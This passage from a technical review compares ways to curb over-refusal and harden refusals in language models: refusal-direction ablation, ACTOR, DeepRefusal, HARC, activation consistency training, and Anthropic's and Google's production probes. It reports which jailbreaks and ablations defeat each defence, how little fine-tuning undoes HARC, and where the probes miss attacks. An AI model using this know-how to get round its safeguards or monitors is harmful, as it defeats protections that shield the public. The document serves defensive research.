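| SCANS | 80.4 / 99.2 | 63.5 / 93.7 |
| Orthogonalised ablation | 86.4 / 99.4 | 75.6 / 91.0 |
| ACTOR | 90.7 / 99.0 | 77.0 / 92.5 |

These results also support orthogonalised ablation, whose original tests relied on phrase matching. ACTOR did only slightly better, and it had the advantage of training on prompts from four of the five test sets. On the fifth, OKTest, Llama answered 93.7% of the prompts after ACTOR, 89.3% after ablation and 99.0% with SCANS.

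A better argument for retraining is that ablation depends heavily on the dataset used to compute its vector. When Dabas and colleagues computed the vector from OKTest instead of OR-Bench, Llama's average compliance fell from 86.4% to 63.9%, barely above the unedited model's. ACTOR was much less sensitive than SCANS to the choice of harmful prompts, but while it worked when layer 13 was trained, it had almost no effect with layer 5 or 25.

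The harmful requests in this comparison were all plainly worded. Steering against over-refusal has made other models easier to jailbreak, and ACTOR could have the same side effect.

### Learning to refuse without the direction

Xie and colleagues use ablation to make refusal sturdier. Their method, DeepRefusal, trains a model to refuse harmful requests while randomly removing its refusal direction:

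x′ = x − QM(x · u)u

Q is 1 or 0 for each layer, and M is 1 or 0 for each token at that layer. Each is 1 with probability p. At the recommended setting of p = 0.5, the method ablates a given token at a given layer a quarter of the time. The model can't rely on the direction being there, so it has to learn other ways to refuse. Some training examples also start with 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful reply, which teaches the model to stop partway through one.

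Training took about 45 minutes on one A100 GPU, using 2,000 harmful examples, 4,000 everyday ones and 500 from XSTest and OR-Bench. In Llama-3-8B, it cut the success rate of CodeAttack from 87.1% to 0.2%, prefill attacks from 86.8% to 0.4%, and adversarial suffixes from 24% to 2%. Ablating the refusal direction made the original model answer 92.5% of harmful requests but the retrained model only 0.2%, even when the researchers recomputed the direction for the retrained model.

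Gemma-7B became about as secure, but the other two models didn't. CodeAttack still succeeded 73.5% of the time on Mistral-7B, and ablation still worked on 36.9% of requests in Llama-2-7B.

Xie and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B with different values of p, including p = 0, which removes the random ablation but keeps the rest of the training the same. Comparing these runs shows what the ablation adds.

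| p | Suffix attacks that succeeded (%) | Harmless prompts refused (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50 | 20.0 |
| 0.3 | 22 | 23.5 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 28.5 |
| 0.7 | 2 | 40.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 49.5 |

The ablation stopped nearly all the suffix attacks but raised over-refusal by 8.5 points. The harmless prompts came from XSTest and OR-Bench, and the model still refused more than a quarter of them after training on other prompts from the same sets. The researchers don't give the original model's refusal rate, so the full effect on over-refusal is unknown.

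The protection carried over to other languages without extra training data, which is an advantage over a monitor calibrated on English prompts. On harmful requests in French, Chinese, Tamil, Marathi and Malayalam, the attack success rate for Llama-3-8B fell from 20–29% to below 1%.

Like training on varied refusals, DeepRefusal may make over-refusal harder to fix later with a single vector, though Xie and colleagues didn't test this.

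### Tying harmfulness to refusal

HARC, the training method that Chua and colleagues built on their analysis of DAN, PAIR and CodeAttack, addresses jailbreaks that suppress one signal and leave the other. It trains the model to produce the harmfulness and refusal signals together. Let h be the activation's cosine similarity to the harmfulness direction at the end of the instruction, and r its similarity to the refusal direction at the closing tokens. The penalties are:

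harmful prompt: max(0, m − h) + max(0, m − r)

harmless prompt: max(0, h) + max(0, r)

The margin m is the level that both signals should reach on a harmful prompt. If m is 0.5 and a roleplay attack has h = 0.6 and r = 0.1, the penalty is 0 + 0.4, so training raises only the refusal signal. HARC applies the same penalties to the average activation over the first 32 tokens of the reply, because some attacks hide the harm until the model starts writing. Another term keeps the model's replies to harmless prompts close to the original ones.

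The table gives average success over four kinds of jailbreak, and the percentage of harmless prompts refused on XSTest and CoCoNot, another over-refusal test.

| Model | Method | Attack success | XSTest refused | CoCoNot refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No change | 43.0 | 10.9 | 7.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Ordinary fine-tuning | 15.7 | 23.9 | 27.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | CAST (gated steering) | 35.5 | 28.3 | 26.2 |
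| Llama-3.1-8B | HARC | 9.2 | 3.5 | 8.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | No change | 63.2 | 9.1 | 9.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary fine-tuning | 25.7 | 33.9 | 40.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | CAST (gated steering) | 58.9 | 12.6 | 13.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | HARC | 13.3 | 2.6 | 4.2 |

HARC beat gated steering on every measure here, though CAST's results vary greatly with its set-up. Ordinary fine-tuning used the same prompts as HARC, so the choice of prompts doesn't explain HARC's lead over it. But it lacked HARC's term for protecting harmless replies, which may account for some of the difference in over-refusal.

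The training reduced CodeAttack's success rate only from 35% to 29% on Llama and from 42% to 34% on Qwen. CodeAttack prompts produce little of either signal, so the training has little to strengthen. On Llama-3.1-70B, CodeAttack's success rate fell from 68.8% to 24.2%, and the other attacks' rates fell below 1%.

Chua and colleagues didn't test HARC against an attacker who knows about it, but they found that someone who has the model's weights can undo it by training the model on about 160 harmful examples.

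### Matching the plain request

In *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026) retrain the model without starting from a refusal direction. They pair a harmful request with a jailbreak version of it, then train the model so that its activations on the jailbreak match the original model's activations on the plain request. If the original model refuses the plain request, the retrained model should refuse the jailbreak too.

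The loss is the squared distance between the two sets of activations, summed over every layer and about six shared closing tokens. The training set had only about 100 pairs and 100 everyday prompts. The tests covered five reasoning models and used both fixed jailbreaks and an attacker model trained against each defended model. The attacker got 40 tries per request, and the attack counted as successful if any of them worked.

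| Model | Fixed jailbreaks: success (%) | Trained attacker: success (%) | MMLU accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 63.2 → 2.4 | 100 → 14 | 60.9 → 57.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.6 → 0 | 100 → 0 | 80.3 → 75.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 12.2 → 4.5 | 94 → 1 | 83.1 → 75.2 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 73.5 → 11.2 | 88 → 33 | 69.6 → 66.9 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 30.0 → 1.0 | 97 → 0 | 75.9 → 70.1 |

These are strong results against a persistent attacker, but the models lost 2.7 to 7.9 points on general knowledge. HARC changed MMLU scores by only 0.1 points in its two main models.

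The protection doesn't seem to depend on the model reasoning its way to a refusal. When the researchers replaced the defended models' reasoning with the original model's reasoning in favour of complying, the defended models still refused at least 98% of the jailbreaks.

Shah and colleagues then looked for a direction that would reproduce the effect without training. They averaged the difference between the trained and original models' activations at the closing tokens, and added the result to the original model. At a strength of 5, Qwen3-8B refused 61.2% of jailbreaks and no harmless prompts. At a strength of 10, it refused all the jailbreaks but also 20.7% of the harmless prompts. In Qwen3-1.7B, the strongest setting blocked 99% of jailbreaks but also made the model refuse 56.1% of harmless prompts. The effect was only partial in the other three models.

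Steering Qwen3-8B worked as well against jailbreaks as training it did, but only by making the model refuse a fifth of harmless prompts. Shah and colleagues didn't test the trained models for over-refusal, so their results don't show whether training avoids this problem.

### Trained probes in Claude and Gemini

A trained probe and the refusal direction both use the model's activations, and a linear probe also computes a weighted sum, but they are chosen for different purposes. Researchers choose the refusal direction for its effect on the model's behaviour. They train a probe on labelled examples only to predict the label, so adding its weights to the activations may not change what the model does. A probe can also flag a harmful exchange when the model shows no sign of refusing.

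*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's probe for detecting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. At each token, the probe computes a score from the activations of all the model's layers, joined into one list. It continues scoring as the model generates its reply, so it can catch harm that appears only there. Most of its training data came from conversations that other models generated according to a set of rules about allowed and forbidden content.

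Each training label covers a whole exchange, but a harmful exchange may start innocently. The loss therefore gives more weight to tokens with higher scores:

weight of token t = exp(zₜ) / sum of exp(z) over all tokens

If three tokens score −2, 0 and 3, their weights are 0.6%, 4.7% and 94.7%. The probe can therefore score the innocent opening of a harmful exchange as harmless without much penalty. In a harmless exchange, a single mistakenly high score gets most of the weight, so training penalises it heavily. Cunningham and colleagues also average the scores over 16 neighbouring tokens during training, so that a single odd token can't trigger a flag.

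When the probe's score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a separate classifier, a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 trained for the job. The final score combines both:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The researchers tested this on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic for a month starting December 1, 2025, as a shadow deployment, which records what a system would do without applying its decisions to the live service. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the whole system would have refused 0.05% of queries. A provider that refused everything the probe flagged would have blocked about 110 times as many.

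Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the 0.05% as the refusal rate on harmless queries, down 87% from the original system's 0.38%. But the paper defines the rate as a share of all queries, so some of those refusals may have been correct. It also lists a rate of 0.073% for its own version of the previous system, which makes the improvement look much smaller. The new system's clearest gain is that it adds only about 1% to the computation on Claude Opus 4 traffic, compared with 23.7% for the original.

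In 198,000 attempts over about 1,700 hours, testers found one serious vulnerability, meaning an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight weapons questions. An earlier two-stage version without the probe had five in 569,000 attempts. At that rate, we'd expect about 1.7 in the newer test, so finding only one doesn't show that the probe made the system safer.

Anthropic argues that an attacker would find it much harder to manipulate a model's internal representations than its output. Experiments on open models give some reason to doubt this, because suffixes and rewording both change the signals that detectors use. The probe alone also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, which is another reason to have a second check.

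Some detectors fall between a probe and a full classifier. In an earlier comparison, Anthropic found that a detector that needed one extra layer of computation slightly outperformed a standalone classifier, but cautioned that testers should attack it directly before anyone trusts the result.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind probe for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. It uses activations from one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash and checks only the input. A simple linear probe that averaged over the whole prompt missed 99% of attacks hidden in very long prompts, because thousands of harmless tokens outweighed the few harmful ones. The chosen probe instead averages over windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest result.

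The table compares this probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, which the researchers prompted to act as a classifier.

| Test | Probe (%) | Gemini 2.5 Flash (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False alarms: short coding prompts | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| False alarms: very long coding prompts | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| False alarms: harmless security questions | 6.7 | 14.1 |
| Missed: short attacks | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| Missed: attacks in very long prompts | 3.0 | 6.1 |
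| Missed: attacks over several turns | 26.3 | 13.5 |
| Missed: known jailbreaks | 2.4 | 8.7 |
| Missed: attacks rewritten as stories | 42.5 | 20.7 |

These false-alarm rates come from test sets, so they aren't comparable with Anthropic's 0.05%, which is a refusal rate on live traffic after two checks.

Google's two-stage system also differs from Anthropic's. It accepts the probe's decision when the score is very high or very low, and sends only the cases in between to Gemini. The combination made fewer errors than either part alone when about 8% of prompts went to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers also report that a combination can beat Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. The margins of error were wide, however. Kramár and colleagues warn that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

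They report that this work informed the deployment of probes in public versions of Gemini. The production systems in both papers use trained probes, not projections onto a refusal direction or steering along one. Some companies may still use the refusal direction, since companies don't publish all their safeguards, but these papers aren't evidence that any do.

### Which approach suits which provider?

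For over-refusal, orthogonalised ablation is a sensible first attempt. It needs only a few hundred prompts and no training, and it adds no computation at inference once the weights are edited. ACTOR is also worth trying if a team can train the model, since it did slightly better and was less sensitive to its data. Trained probes can only block answers, so they can't reduce over-refusal.

Some retraining methods are easy to undo, so reversibility gives steering little advantage over them. DeepRefusal, HARC and activation consistency training store their changes in small add-on matrices that an engineer can remove, and undoing ACTOR requires only a saved copy of one layer. Steering is easier to adjust, because an engineer can change its strength for a single request, while changing the balance between safety and over-refusal in a retrained model requires training and testing it again.

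A company that releases its weights has to rely on retraining, because users can switch off a probe or a steering step. DeepRefusal is the better fit because it resists ablation in most of the models tested. However, further training undoes HARC, and the DeepRefusal paper didn't test whether it would undo DeepRefusal too.

For a company that hosts its own model, the choice depends on the kind of harm. HARC covers many kinds of harmful request at once and has the best measured balance between resisting jailbreaks and avoiding over-refusal. A probe with a second check is better suited to a narrow, severe danger such as biological weapons, if the company can produce enough labelled examples. The company could use both, but retraining the model changes the activations that the probe reads, so the company would have to retrain or at least recalibrate the probe after each change to the model.
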